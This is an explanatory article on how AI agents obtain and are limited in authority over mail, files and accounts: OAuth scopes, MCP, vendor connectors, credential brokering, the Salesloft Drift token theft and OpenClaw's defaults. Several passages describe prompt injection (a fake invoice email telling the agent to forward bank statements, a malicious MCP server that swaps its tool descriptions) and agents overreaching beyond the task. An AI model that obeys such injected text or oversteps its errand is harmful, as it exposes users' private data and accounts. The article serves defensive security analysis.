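# Access control and containment for AI agents that act on personal email, files and accounts

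## How an AI agent comes to act on someone's accounts

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions. Agents now search people's mailboxes, send replies, create and change files, and use online accounts. An agent needs authority for each of these actions, which in practice means a password, key or token that the service accepts. Access control governs how much authority an agent holds and on what terms, while containment limits the harm it can do when it errs or someone manipulates it.

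Two designs have become common. In one, a company runs the agent and supplies connectors, which are ready-made links to services such as Gmail. The user authorizes each connector separately, and its permissions are usually limited. In the other, users run the agent's software on their own machines. The best-known self-hosted agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Its users message it through apps such as Telegram, and they often give it broad credentials that remain valid after any one task ends. Least privilege, an old principle of computer security under which a program should have only the authority its task needs, is a standard for judging both designs.

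Suppose a user writes to an agent: "Find the plumber's invoice in my mail, save a note of it in my tax folder, and reply that I will pay on Friday." The errand takes four operations:

1. search the mailbox for messages about a plumber's invoice;
2. open the message that holds the invoice, with any attachment;
3. create one new file in the tax folder;
4. send one reply, in that conversation, to the plumber's address.

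The agent doesn't need to delete mail, change existing files or write to anyone else to carry out the request. It also doesn't need to move money, because the reply is only a promise to pay.

### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work for people by "repeatedly calling tools in a loop". A tool is any operation that software offers to the model, such as a mail search. The model only produces text, so a second program, the harness, runs the search and does everything else. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* counts all code, configuration and execution logic outside the model as part of the harness.

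The plumber errand would run roughly as follows. The harness sends the model the user's sentence and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request for one operation, in this case searching the mail for particular words. The harness checks the call against any rules it has, may ask the user to approve it, and then contacts the mail service with a credential it holds. The mail service returns three messages. The harness adds them to the text the model has received so far and runs the model again. This time the model returns a call to open one of the three. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer for the user or the harness stops the cycle.

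In this arrangement only the harness uses the credential, so the model never has to receive it. But many agents can also run commands and code, and if that code runs on the machine that stores the credentials, the model can reach them. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this problem and the company's answer, a hosted service that runs the harness separately from the sandbox (the isolated environment where code executes) and keeps credentials out of the sandbox. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

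### The Model Context Protocol

Every online service has its own format for requests, so a harness that works with ten services would need custom code for each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced as an open-source framework in November 2024, replaces this custom code with a shared format. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), called it the "de facto standard" for connecting AI-driven services. The protocol's main developer kits had close to half a billion downloads a month when its current version came out on 28 July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

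An MCP server is a program that offers tools, for example by standing in front of a mail service, and an MCP client is the part of the harness that talks to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the two requests that matter most. With `tools/list` the client fetches the available tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. With `tools/call` it runs one of them. The first operation of the errand might look like this, with an invented tool name and without the fields that identify the client:

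```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_mail",
    "arguments": { "query": "plumber invoice" }
  }
}
```

The server returns a result, and the client passes it to the model. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model selects them from context without the user having to name them. It also recommends that a person be able to deny any call and that the client show the user a call's inputs before sending them. These are recommendations ("SHOULD"), not requirements ("MUST"), so a harness can follow the protocol and still run every call without asking anyone.

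MCP carries requests but does not itself limit what they may do. The specification requires servers to implement "proper access controls", and a server may list fewer tools for a caller with narrow permissions, but the server's developer decides the details. In May 2026 the NSA found that many implementations had no authentication, and that those with it often did not distinguish permission to read from permission to delete. The credential that the mail or file service checks provides a firmer limit.

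### How a service recognizes the caller

The simplest credential is the user's own password, which lets the harness log in as the user. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes three problems with sharing a password with a program. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form. It also gains far more access than it needs. Finally, the user cannot shut it out without changing the password, which shuts out every other program that uses that password.

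After a person logs in to a website, the service gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with each later request in place of the password. An agent that controls the browser can therefore do nearly anything the person could do there until the login session ends. An API key is a long string that a service issues so that programs can call it without a login page. Some services let the user restrict a key to certain operations, and many keys keep working until someone deletes them.

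OAuth, the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons, replaces the shared password with a token. In the errand, the harness sends the user's browser to the mail provider's authorization server. The user logs in there, so the harness never receives the password. The user then agrees to a list of permissions, and the authorization server sends the browser back with a temporary code. The harness exchanges this code for an access token, which it attaches to each later request. The mail service checks the token before it responds.

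Each token has a scope, meaning the kinds of operation it permits. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the standard's next version, gives the example of a program that only needs to read, so it requests a read-only scope and obtains a token that cannot update anything. The service enforces the scope, and the model cannot override it. If a harness with a read-only token tried to send the plumber's reply, the mail service would refuse with the standard's `insufficient_scope` error. However, a token that permits sending mail will generally permit sending it to anyone.

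A connector with modest permissions can still hold a credential that works after the task is done. Access tokens tend to expire quickly; the example in the 2012 standard for their use lasts 3,600 seconds. But the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the harness exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. The provider decides how long the refresh token lasts.

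### Why possession is enough

Most OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines these as tokens that anyone who holds them can use in the same ways as any other holder. The service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and has a scope that covers the request, but it does not require proof that the caller is the program to which the provider issued the token. Session cookies and API keys generally work the same way.

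This helps make OAuth practical, but it also means that the server cannot distinguish one use of a token from any other use that the scope permits, as *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains. A reply to the plumber and a message to a stranger arrive with the same token, and the server accepts both.

Hardt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens, which a service accepts only from a caller that can prove it knows a secret. Someone who copied only the token could not use it, but an agent could still misuse its own token because its harness also has the secret.

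### Three sources of harm

Prompt injection occurs when the agent reads some material and wrongly treats text in it as instructions. An outsider could send the user an email with the subject "Plumber invoice" that contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the latest bank statements to a certain address. The search returns the email, the harness adds it to the model's text, and the model may then produce a call that forwards the statements. The outsider needs no password or technical skill, and the mail service receives a valid request from a program the user authorized.

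A harness cannot discard every instruction that comes from outside, because agents depend on some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarize a software issue, discovers on the page that the issue depends on another, and summarizes both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Both criteria matter in the plumber errand. If the real invoice asks customers to quote a reference number when they reply, the user would want the agent to comply, although the instruction came from outside. A line about bank statements in the same invoice also comes from outside, but it goes far beyond the errand.

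Injected text can also arrive in a tool's description. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected one MCP client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions caused the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. To hide the attack, the server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use, so a user who inspected the tool at installation would have seen only the harmless description.

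The agent can make mistakes without any outsider's involvement. It might open last year's invoice, write the note over an existing file, or copy the reply to everyone in the conversation. It might also overreach, meaning act beyond what the user requested, by paying the invoice when the user asked only for a promise to pay. The same prompt can yield different outputs on different runs, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. An error rate that may be tolerable for accidents can be too high when there is an attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a safeguard that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time. An attacker can search for inputs that fall in the other 1%.

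A thief with a copy of the agent's token can send requests straight to the mail service, bypassing the harness's rules and approval prompts. Only the provider's own limits still apply: the token's scope and expiry date, any requirement to prove possession of a secret, and the user's power to revoke the token. In May 2026 the NSA warned that MCP did not specify how to refresh or revoke tokens, and that an attacker who hijacked a session could impersonate a legitimate client. The July version of MCP abolished the protocol's own sessions, so attackers can no longer hijack those, but they can still steal bearer tokens and website logins.

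These sources can combine. An injected instruction may lead an agent to send out an API key it can read, and the thief can keep using the key after the conversation ends. In an engineering article, Anthropic divides the risk of deploying agents into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, its "blast radius". Better training can make injections and mistakes less likely. The damage that an injection, a mistake or a thief can do to an account depends largely on what the credential permits.

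### Who runs the harness and what authority it holds

A vendor's agent often has narrow permissions and a self-hosted one often has broad permissions. But who hosts an agent doesn't determine how broad its permissions are, and all four combinations occur or are easy to set up.

| | Scoped token | Broad credential |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor runs the harness | Claude with its Gmail connector (2026) | OpenAI's Operator (2025), working in websites where the user has logged in |
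| User runs the harness | OpenClaw (2026), if its owner supplies only a read-only mail token | OpenClaw (2026) with a mailbox password, API keys or a logged-in browser |

Operator was a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. The browser ran on OpenAI's machines, and the user logged in to websites inside it. The agent therefore had a full login session, with no OAuth scope to limit what it could do there. Christodorescu and colleagues include a prompt injection against Operator among their eleven case studies of attacks on agents.

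OpenClaw appears twice because its owner decides how much authority it has. OAuth allows this, since Hardt and colleagues define a client without regard to whether it runs on a server, a desktop or some other device. An OpenClaw agent with only a read-only mail token could find the plumber's invoice and save the note on its own machine, but the mail service would refuse to send the reply. With the mailbox password, the same agent could send the reply and also empty the mailbox. "Self-hosted" describes only the harness. OpenClaw commonly relies on a model that another company runs, in which case the text of the invoice leaves the user's machine.

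Running an agent on separate hardware doesn't move it from the right-hand column to the left either. Sharma and colleagues mention reports that many people buy a Mac Mini just to run OpenClaw, presumably because they trust that arrangement. A spare computer can protect the files on the main one, but the mail service receives the same credential from either machine, so the agent has the same access to email.

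A connector to a well-known service can also give an agent more access than a task needs. GitHub, which stores software projects in public and private repositories, has an MCP server that lets agents work on them. According to the NSA, users of that server granted its tools blanket access, which could include reading and writing across all their repositories, though a task might have involved only one. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy sensitive material from a private repository and publish it in a public one without the user's knowledge.

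## Delegated access: what vendor-built connectors may do

When someone connects Gmail to Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, the AI company receives an OAuth token instead of the Gmail password. What the agent can do with the mailbox depends partly on the token's scope and partly on settings in the company's software.

### A Gmail connection, step by step

In Claude's case, connecting Gmail and sending the reply to the plumber would go roughly like this:

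1. The user chooses Gmail in Claude's directory of connectors. The connector is an MCP server that Anthropic runs, and as Anthropic's *Claude for Gmail* (2025) explains, it redirects the user to Google for authorization.
2. Google asks the user to log in and shows a consent screen with the permissions that the connector wants.
3. If the user agrees, Google issues a token to the connector.
4. Anthropic stores the token. The company says only that the connector keeps no personal information beyond what OAuth authentication needs, but this presumably includes a lasting credential, because users don't log in to Google again for each conversation.
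5. The user asks for the reply. The model produces a tool call with the address and the text, and Claude's harness applies the approval setting for that tool. If the call may go ahead, the connector passes it to Gmail along with the token.
6. Google checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers sending. Then it sends the email.

The connection is a standing credential, meaning it stays usable after the task is done. Claude can use it in later conversations until the user disconnects Gmail in Claude or in the Google account's settings.

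### What the Gmail scopes permit

Google publishes the scopes that a program can request for Gmail. The table leaves out a few that apply only to add-ons inside Gmail or to administrators.

| Scope | What it permits | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.labels` | See and edit labels | Non-sensitive |
| `gmail.send` | Send email, but not read it | Sensitive |
| `gmail.metadata` | See labels and headers, but not the body of a message | Restricted |
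| `gmail.readonly` | Read all messages and see settings | Restricted |
| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send email | Restricted |
| `gmail.insert` | Add messages to the mailbox | Restricted |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, write and send email, but not delete it permanently without going through the trash | Restricted |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | Change settings and filters | Restricted |
| `mail.google.com` | Read, write, send and permanently delete all email | Restricted |

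The class determines how closely Google examines a program before the public can use it. A company that stores data from restricted scopes on its servers, or transmits it, must undergo a security assessment. The last scope in the table also covers the older protocols that ordinary mail programs use, according to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, so a program that uses them requests the broadest permission.

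Two of these scopes would cover the mail part of the plumber errand, `gmail.readonly` to find the invoice and `gmail.send` to answer it. Together they allow much more than the errand requires, because none of the scopes limits a program to one sender, conversation or recipient. A token that can open the plumber's invoice can also open every other message in the mailbox.

ChatGPT requests broader Gmail access than the pair. OpenAI's *在 ChatGPT 中使用 Google 應用程式*, the Chinese edition of a help page on Google apps, lists a single Gmail scope, `gmail.modify`. That scope also lets ChatGPT change existing messages, for example by moving them to the trash.

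Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Google's consent screen mentions permission to send email, but it does not name the scopes Claude requests. Claude's features suggest `gmail.modify` or an equivalent combination. Claude can read, draft and send messages and organize them with labels, and Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* says it can also mark messages as spam. Users can check what Claude requests by reading Google's consent screen before they agree.

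### Google's limit and the vendor's limit

Google enforces the scope, while the vendor decides which tools the model can call and which calls need approval. Anthropic notes that its restrictions only narrow what the connected service already permits. OpenAI says that changing an app's permission setting in ChatGPT only changes when ChatGPT requires approval to use access it already has.

The difference matters when something goes wrong at the vendor. Suppose a company lets Claude search and summarize its employees' email but blocks the sending tool, a setup Anthropic suggests. Claude can no longer send email, but if the connector's token still has a scope that covers sending, Google would accept an email from a thief who had copied the token, or from the connector itself if a fault in Anthropic's software let the call through. Only a token whose scope excludes sending would stop either one.

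OpenAI ties its settings to Google's more closely. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT in an organization requests the scopes needed for the actions an administrator has enabled, and Google then checks whether the organization has approved those scopes. Disabling an action can therefore reduce the access ChatGPT requests. This should help with Google Drive, where OpenAI lists separate scopes for reading files and for full access. It probably makes no difference with Gmail, because OpenAI lists only `gmail.modify`, so a workspace that wants ChatGPT to read mail would have to grant a token that can also send it.

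Some services offer less choice at the consent stage. When an administrator connects ChatGPT to Outlook for a whole organization, Microsoft's screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions, so the administrator must accept the whole request or cancel it. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* adds that one request may cover several apps.

### Claude's settings in December 2026

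Until August 2026, Claude could search a Gmail account and draft replies, but the user had to send them. Anthropic then let Claude send, reply to and forward messages. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, reported at the launch that users could choose whether Claude needed approval before it sent a message. An outdated Anthropic guide still describes the Gmail connector as read-only and tells users that Claude can't create, send or modify messages.

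According to Engadget, the connector's read-only tools default to "Always allow", and tools that write or delete default to "Needs approval". The user can change either setting or block a tool. Under these defaults, Claude would look for the plumber's invoice without asking, then show the user the reply and wait for approval.

However, the defaults now depend on Claude's mode. In Manual mode the user approves each action. In Auto mode an automated check reviews actions instead, allowing those it classifies as safe and blocking those it classifies as risky. In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On its help page for the Google connectors, Anthropic promises approval by default only "outside Auto mode" and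 warns that the automated check can miss risky actions. If a Pro subscriber has never changed a setting, Claude may therefore send the plumber's reply without asking. Anyone who wants to see each email first can switch to Manual or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

Anthropic's published test results supporting Auto mode come from Claude Code, its programming agent, where the dangerous actions were mostly commands. An automated reviewer may be good at recognizing a command that deletes a database but much worse at recognizing an email that a particular user would not want a particular person to receive.

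For organizations, Anthropic describes three "gates" between a connector and an employee: an owner has to make the connector available to the organization, the employee's role has to include it, and the employee has to connect their own account. Owners can also set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for everybody, which members can't override. If an employee's role and the organization's setting differ, Claude applies the stricter one. Anthropic expects most organizations to start with read-only access and add write access once a group has shown a need for it.

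Two options weaken this arrangement. An owner can authorize some connectors once for the whole organization, so employees get access at their first login without connecting anything themselves. An organization can also build a custom connector that uses one shared credential. Claude can then reach whatever that credential can, so an employee who is allowed to see only one folder in the underlying service could access the others through Claude.

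### ChatGPT's settings in December 2026

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads anything. Under "Allow read actions", it reads freely but asks before making changes. "Allow low-risk actions", the default, lets ChatGPT approve minor actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts, and OpenAI labels it as elevated risk. OpenAI does not offer it as a standard account-wide setting, though it may be available for individual apps.

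OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review. In June 2026, when ChatGPT's email-sending feature was new, TechRadar's reviewer could open the exact message ChatGPT planned to send and then had to click "Allow" (*I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*). The prompt may also include an "Always allow" button on some personal accounts, but OpenAI does not offer it to members of organization-managed workspaces.

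ChatGPT can also start work without a request from the user at that moment. Eligible users can create a task that runs whenever a new message arrives in Gmail, optionally limited to certain senders or subjects. The existing permissions still apply, and the task pauses if an action needs approval. But an outsider can now start the agent by sending an email, and any outsider can do this if the task doesn't restrict senders. That makes prompt injection easier to attempt, since the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to make a request.

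Disabling a search action may also leave the information available to ChatGPT, even if an administrator assumes otherwise. ChatGPT can keep a synced, indexed copy of content from some connected apps to answer faster, and OpenAI cautions administrators that controls on direct actions do not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from synced data.

### Using a password without seeing it

Many websites have no connector, so an agent that works there has to log in as the user would. Credential brokering lets it do this without being told the password. A separate program holds the password, asks the user for permission and types it into the login page. On 16 July 2026 the password manager 1Password launched an integration of this kind with Claude. In *1Password for Claude*, Cohen and Culea (2026) present it as better than either giving the agent a password or stopping to do the task oneself.

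According to 1Password, when Claude reaches a login page, it sends a request that names the site and may give a reason. 1Password treats the request as untrusted. It uses the text to look for matching logins and shows it to the user, but the text cannot release a password. The user approves the suggested login, picks a different one or refuses. After approval, 1Password's desktop program sends the login to its browser extension over an encrypted channel, and the extension fills in the page. Claude stops reading the page in the meantime. If the login fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.

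Claude learns which login it used, including the username, but never receives the password or one-time code. The extension keeps approved logins in memory only and discards them when the task ends, when the browser closes or after nine hours, whichever comes first. It fills in a login only on pages that match the websites saved with that login, so a fake bank page at a different address would not receive it. While Claude controls a tab, the extension also hides its buttons in that tab so that Claude can't click them to reach other logins.

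As of December 2026, 1Password for Claude works only on Macs. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta for paying customers that is off by default for Team and Enterprise plans.

Brokering keeps the password out of the model's context, so an injected instruction can't make Claude reveal it. But 1Password lists among its "accepted risks" that the agent acts inside the signed-in session, where only the agent's own safeguards govern what it does. Both companies describe access as ending with the task, which is accurate only for the password. Discarding the password does not log the browser out of the website, and the session normally lasts until the site ends it or someone logs out.

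### The authority of a logged-in browser

A vendor's agent that works in a logged-in browser, as Operator did, can do whatever the user's session allows. For example, Google stops an agent with a `gmail.modify` token from changing the mailbox's filters or permanently deleting a message, but the same agent in a browser logged in to Gmail can do both through the ordinary web page, where no scope applies.

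The remaining limit is the one the vendor sets. In Claude's browser extension, the user can approve actions manually, leave them to an automated check or skip approvals. Anthropic warns that in the last mode nothing checks Claude's actions automatically. An injected instruction that got past the model would then face only whatever checks the website applies to its own users, such as asking for a password again before changing an address.

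The vendor's software can also have flaws. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* mentions researchers' report that a flaw in the Claude extension for Chrome could let malicious extensions read a user's data and take actions in their accounts. A token with a limited scope would have restricted those actions somewhat.

### The argument for connectors

The case for preferring a vendor's connector to a broad credential on one's own machine can be set out in three premises:

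- The service enforces the scope, so an agent that errs or follows an injected instruction still can't go beyond it.
- The vendor narrows the agent's authority further, by choosing its tools and asking for approval.
- The vendor watches over a system with many users, and when it finds a fault it can repair it for all of them at once.

If all three hold, a user without the time or skill to secure an agent gets a good deal of protection for free.

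The premise about the scope is the most solid, because it does not rely on the model or the vendor behaving well. But the scopes are coarse. `gmail.modify` permits most of the harm a person would fear from an agent in their mailbox, such as sending private letters to a stranger. It does prevent the agent from permanently deleting mail, changing filters, or reaching services the user has not connected, which makes it safer than sharing a password. These restrictions still fall well short of limiting the agent to its task, and a vendor that requests one broad scope for convenience when two narrower ones would suffice gives up some of that protection.

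The tool list and approval settings can be much more specific than a scope. They can let an agent draft email but not send it, which no Gmail scope can do because `gmail.compose` covers both. But the vendor can also expand what they allow. Claude's connector gained the ability to send email in August 2026, and two months later Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default in most of its apps. When OpenAI added new Google actions to ChatGPT in June 2026, it warned administrators that members of some workspaces might be able to use them immediately unless someone turned them off. Google asks for consent again only if a new action needs a scope that the token lacks. A user who reviewed the settings in spring 2026 could therefore have been wrong about them by autumn, even without changing any.

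A vendor's ability to monitor and repair has to be judged by its performance, and the best-documented test so far is a theft in 2025.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift was an AI chat program that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, sold it with links to other services, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these links, much as Anthropic and OpenAI hold tokens for Gmail.

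The attackers began with Salesloft itself, according to the company's account of an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. Between March and June 2025, they used access to Salesloft's GitHub account to download material from several repositories and add a guest user. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens.

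According to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They then searched the data for further credentials, including Amazon access keys and passwords. They needed no vulnerability in Salesforce, because it was receiving valid tokens from what appeared to be a program its customers had authorized. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

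One of them was the internet company Cloudflare, which used Salesforce for customer support. Its support tickets contained whatever customers had typed into them, which Cloudflare (2025) acknowledged could include access tokens. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that the company searched the stolen data, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. A token that could only read support tickets could therefore have helped an attacker get into other systems.

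On 9 August the attackers also used tokens for a feature called Drift Email to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts that someone had connected to Drift, and could not move from there to other accounts in the same organization. This is the protection connectors are supposed to provide, and here it worked. With an administrator's stolen password, the attackers might have reached many more accounts.

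The record on monitoring is poor. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. The intrusion into Salesloft's GitHub account had begun months earlier. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that in its 20 August alert, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that tokens had been stolen, so customers had little reason to start looking for passwords in old support tickets. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that the theft affected it. Salesloft had at first indicated that customers who did not use the Salesforce link were safe. Google corrected this on 28 August, when it confirmed that mailboxes had been accessed nineteen days earlier.

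The response went better once it started, because Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke every Drift customer's Salesforce tokens at once, and Google did the same for Drift Email. There is no comparable way to cut off access for hundreds of people who each keep a password on their own machine. But revocation could not bring back the exported data, and the affected companies had to find and replace the credentials in it themselves.

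The theft supports an objection to connectors that has nothing to do with models, which is that a vendor storing tokens for many users is an attractive target. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst as saying that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift. A large vendor probably protects its tokens better than most people protect their laptops, so an individual user's risk may still be lower with the vendor. But a breach of the vendor can expose all its users at once, and individual users can't prevent that by being careful.

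The Drift case suggests what to ask Anthropic and OpenAI about the tokens they hold, but Drift's customers were businesses, and the case is not evidence of how well either company protects those tokens. Sender-constrained tokens would have stopped a thief who copied only the tokens, but not one who also found the secret that goes with them in the same cloud environment. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained why it stored the OAuth tokens in that environment, even after publishing Mandiant's findings. After the theft, Salesloft announced changes that included better logging and reducing privileges to the lowest level each function needed.

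## Standing credentials: what self-hosted agents can do

OpenClaw has no vendor that stores tokens for all its users, so attackers have no central store to target, as they did at Salesloft. Each owner has to protect the passwords, keys and tokens their own agent uses.

Steinberger released the program on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, then OpenClaw three days later. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. In March Chinese authorities restricted its use in government agencies and state-run companies, citing security. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history, with about 388,000 stars (users' bookmarks) by 26 August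 2026. Stars measure interest rather than use, and nobody has a reliable count of how many people run it.

### The plumber errand in OpenClaw

Suppose the owner sends the request about the plumber's invoice from Telegram. It passes through these parts:

```
Telegram → gateway → model → gateway → owner's computer → Gmail
```

The gateway is OpenClaw's harness, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the gateway's work into receiving messages, routing each to the right agent and conversation, running the agent, and storing the results.

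When the Telegram message arrives, the gateway checks that the owner has allowed this sender. This check matters because, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority that the owner gave it.

The gateway then sends the request, the conversation so far, the agent's memory, and descriptions of its tools and skills to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task.

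Suppose also that the owner has installed a command-line mail program and a skill that explains how to use it. The model returns a tool call containing a command, and the gateway runs it on the owner's computer. The mail program uses its stored credential to access Gmail and prints the matching messages, which the gateway passes back to the model. After a few more tool calls, the note is in the tax folder and the reply has gone to the plumber. The gateway reports this on Telegram and saves a transcript.

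Self-hosted agents differ from connectors mainly in having a command line. Claude's Gmail connector gives the model a short list of mail operations, while a command line lets it do nearly everything the owner's computer can do. The tool that searches for an invoice can also open any other file the owner can open, install software or copy a key. If the owner supplied an OAuth token, Gmail still enforces its scope. On the computer, only the operating system's ordinary permissions restrict an OpenClaw agent with default settings.

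### Where the credentials are

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells owners to assume that anything in the folder `~/.openclaw/` may contain secrets or private data. As of September 2026 the most important locations were these:

| Location in `~/.openclaw/` | What it can hold |
|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | Gateway tokens, settings and lists of allowed senders |
| `credentials/` | Logins for chat services such as WhatsApp |
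| `state/openclaw.sqlite` | OAuth access and refresh tokens for MCP servers |
| `agents/<agentId>/agent/openclaw-agent.sqlite` | Logins for model providers, and transcripts of conversations |
| `secrets.json` (optional) | Other secrets that the owner chooses to keep in a file |

The documentation recommends full-disk encryption and file permissions that let only the owner's account read the folder. The permissions keep out other users of the same computer, but not programs that run under the owner's account, which normally include the agent's own commands. An injected instruction could therefore lead the agent to read the tokens for services unrelated to the task.

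Transcripts can hold secrets too, because people paste passwords into chats and commands print keys. OpenClaw always redacts its logs and transcripts, and the owner can add patterns for it to look for. This works well for API keys with a recognizable format, but it can easily miss a password mentioned in an ordinary sentence.

Before version 2.0, a Cloud Security Alliance threat model rated credential storage as a critical problem because OAuth tokens and API keys sat in unencrypted files. In *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, Auth0, which sells login and authorization services, accepts these facts but argues for delegating limited authority instead of encrypting the file. It argues that every skill could read the same file of keys.

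Auth0 has a commercial interest in that answer, but the technical point is sound. An agent that works while its owner is asleep has to be able to decrypt its keys without the owner, and malicious code running under the same account can often do the same. Encryption would still help against someone who copies a disk or a backup. This protection has mattered somewhat more since October 2026, when OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) introduced full backups, which presumably include these files.

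### What runs without approval

By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's computer without an approval prompt. The documentation gives the settings as `security="full"` and `ask="off"` and calls the choice "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". OpenClaw's security page listed the same default in May 2026, before the 2.0 release. The sandbox is also off by default, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. In the errand, the reply would go to the plumber without the owner seeing it first, unless the owner had changed the settings or the model requested approval.

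The developers do this because they design for one trusted owner, or a team whose members trust each other. An owner who installs an agent to run commands gains little from a program that treats those commands as an attack. But an owner's mailbox contains a lot of text from strangers, and the assumption of a trusted operator doesn't cover them.

Under the trust model, owners should first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and finally "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the damage. The default settings follow the first step much better than the last. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and it will not open to a network without authentication. But if someone manipulates the model into following a harmful instruction, the defaults do little to stop the agent from carrying it out.

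The same trust model determines what the project counts as a vulnerability. If a report shows prompt injection but no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox, the maintainers close it as needing no action. In a post defending this approach, OpenClaw counted 109 reports on GitHub that their submitters had rated critical. The maintainers had published 14 and closed 95 as invalid, often because the report showed only that an agent runs commands. Those closures may all be correct under the project's definition. But the definition leaves out most cases in which a hostile email leads the agent to do something harmful, so an owner can learn very little from the closures about how likely such cases are.

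OpenClaw can also do some work without standing credentials. Its "cloud workers" feature runs coding jobs on a temporary machine that receives a new credential for each job, valid for ten minutes, and holds no lasting login for GitHub or the model provider. The owner has to set this up, and it does not cover the mailbox.

### What version 2.0 changed

OpenClaw released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, after nearly seven weeks without a release. In its announcement, it credits 933 contributors and describes easier installation as the starting point. The installer now looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models already on the computer, and the owner can finish the set-up by talking to the agent. The release also moved conversation records into a database (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*) and introduced shared cloud sessions,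 in which an administrator can let another person watch live, make suggestions, write drafts or take part fully.

According to TechSpot, OpenClaw now masks its requests for credentials so that secrets don't reach the chat history or the model, and it can use 1Password as an optional broker. It shows where a plugin comes from before installation and can restrict file access to a workspace. Approval for an automation expires if the automation's behavior changes. OpenClaw's list of changes also includes a ledger of standing approvals and a way to revoke them. According to the *Release notes* for a later version, a plugin update that adds new capabilities must wait until the owner has reviewed them.

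These are improvements, particularly the masking, which blocks a common way for a password to reach the model's provider. The sandbox default and the unprompted commands did not change.

Vigliarolo (2026) criticized the release in The Register under the headline *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire*. He complained that the sandbox doesn't start automatically, that OpenClaw doesn't encrypt the values in its secret store, and that shared sessions have no security boundary at the network or file-system level. He concluded that the release made the program accessible to more people without making it secure by default.

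The last point seems to me the strongest of Vigliarolo's.

An easier installer brings in people who are less likely to find the sandbox setting or understand why it matters. The project's documentation largely supports his view of shared sessions, describing operator roles as guardrails for collaboration, not as isolation between users. In September 2026, an agent outside the sandbox could by default read the transcripts of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users' conversations.

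### NanoClaw's containers

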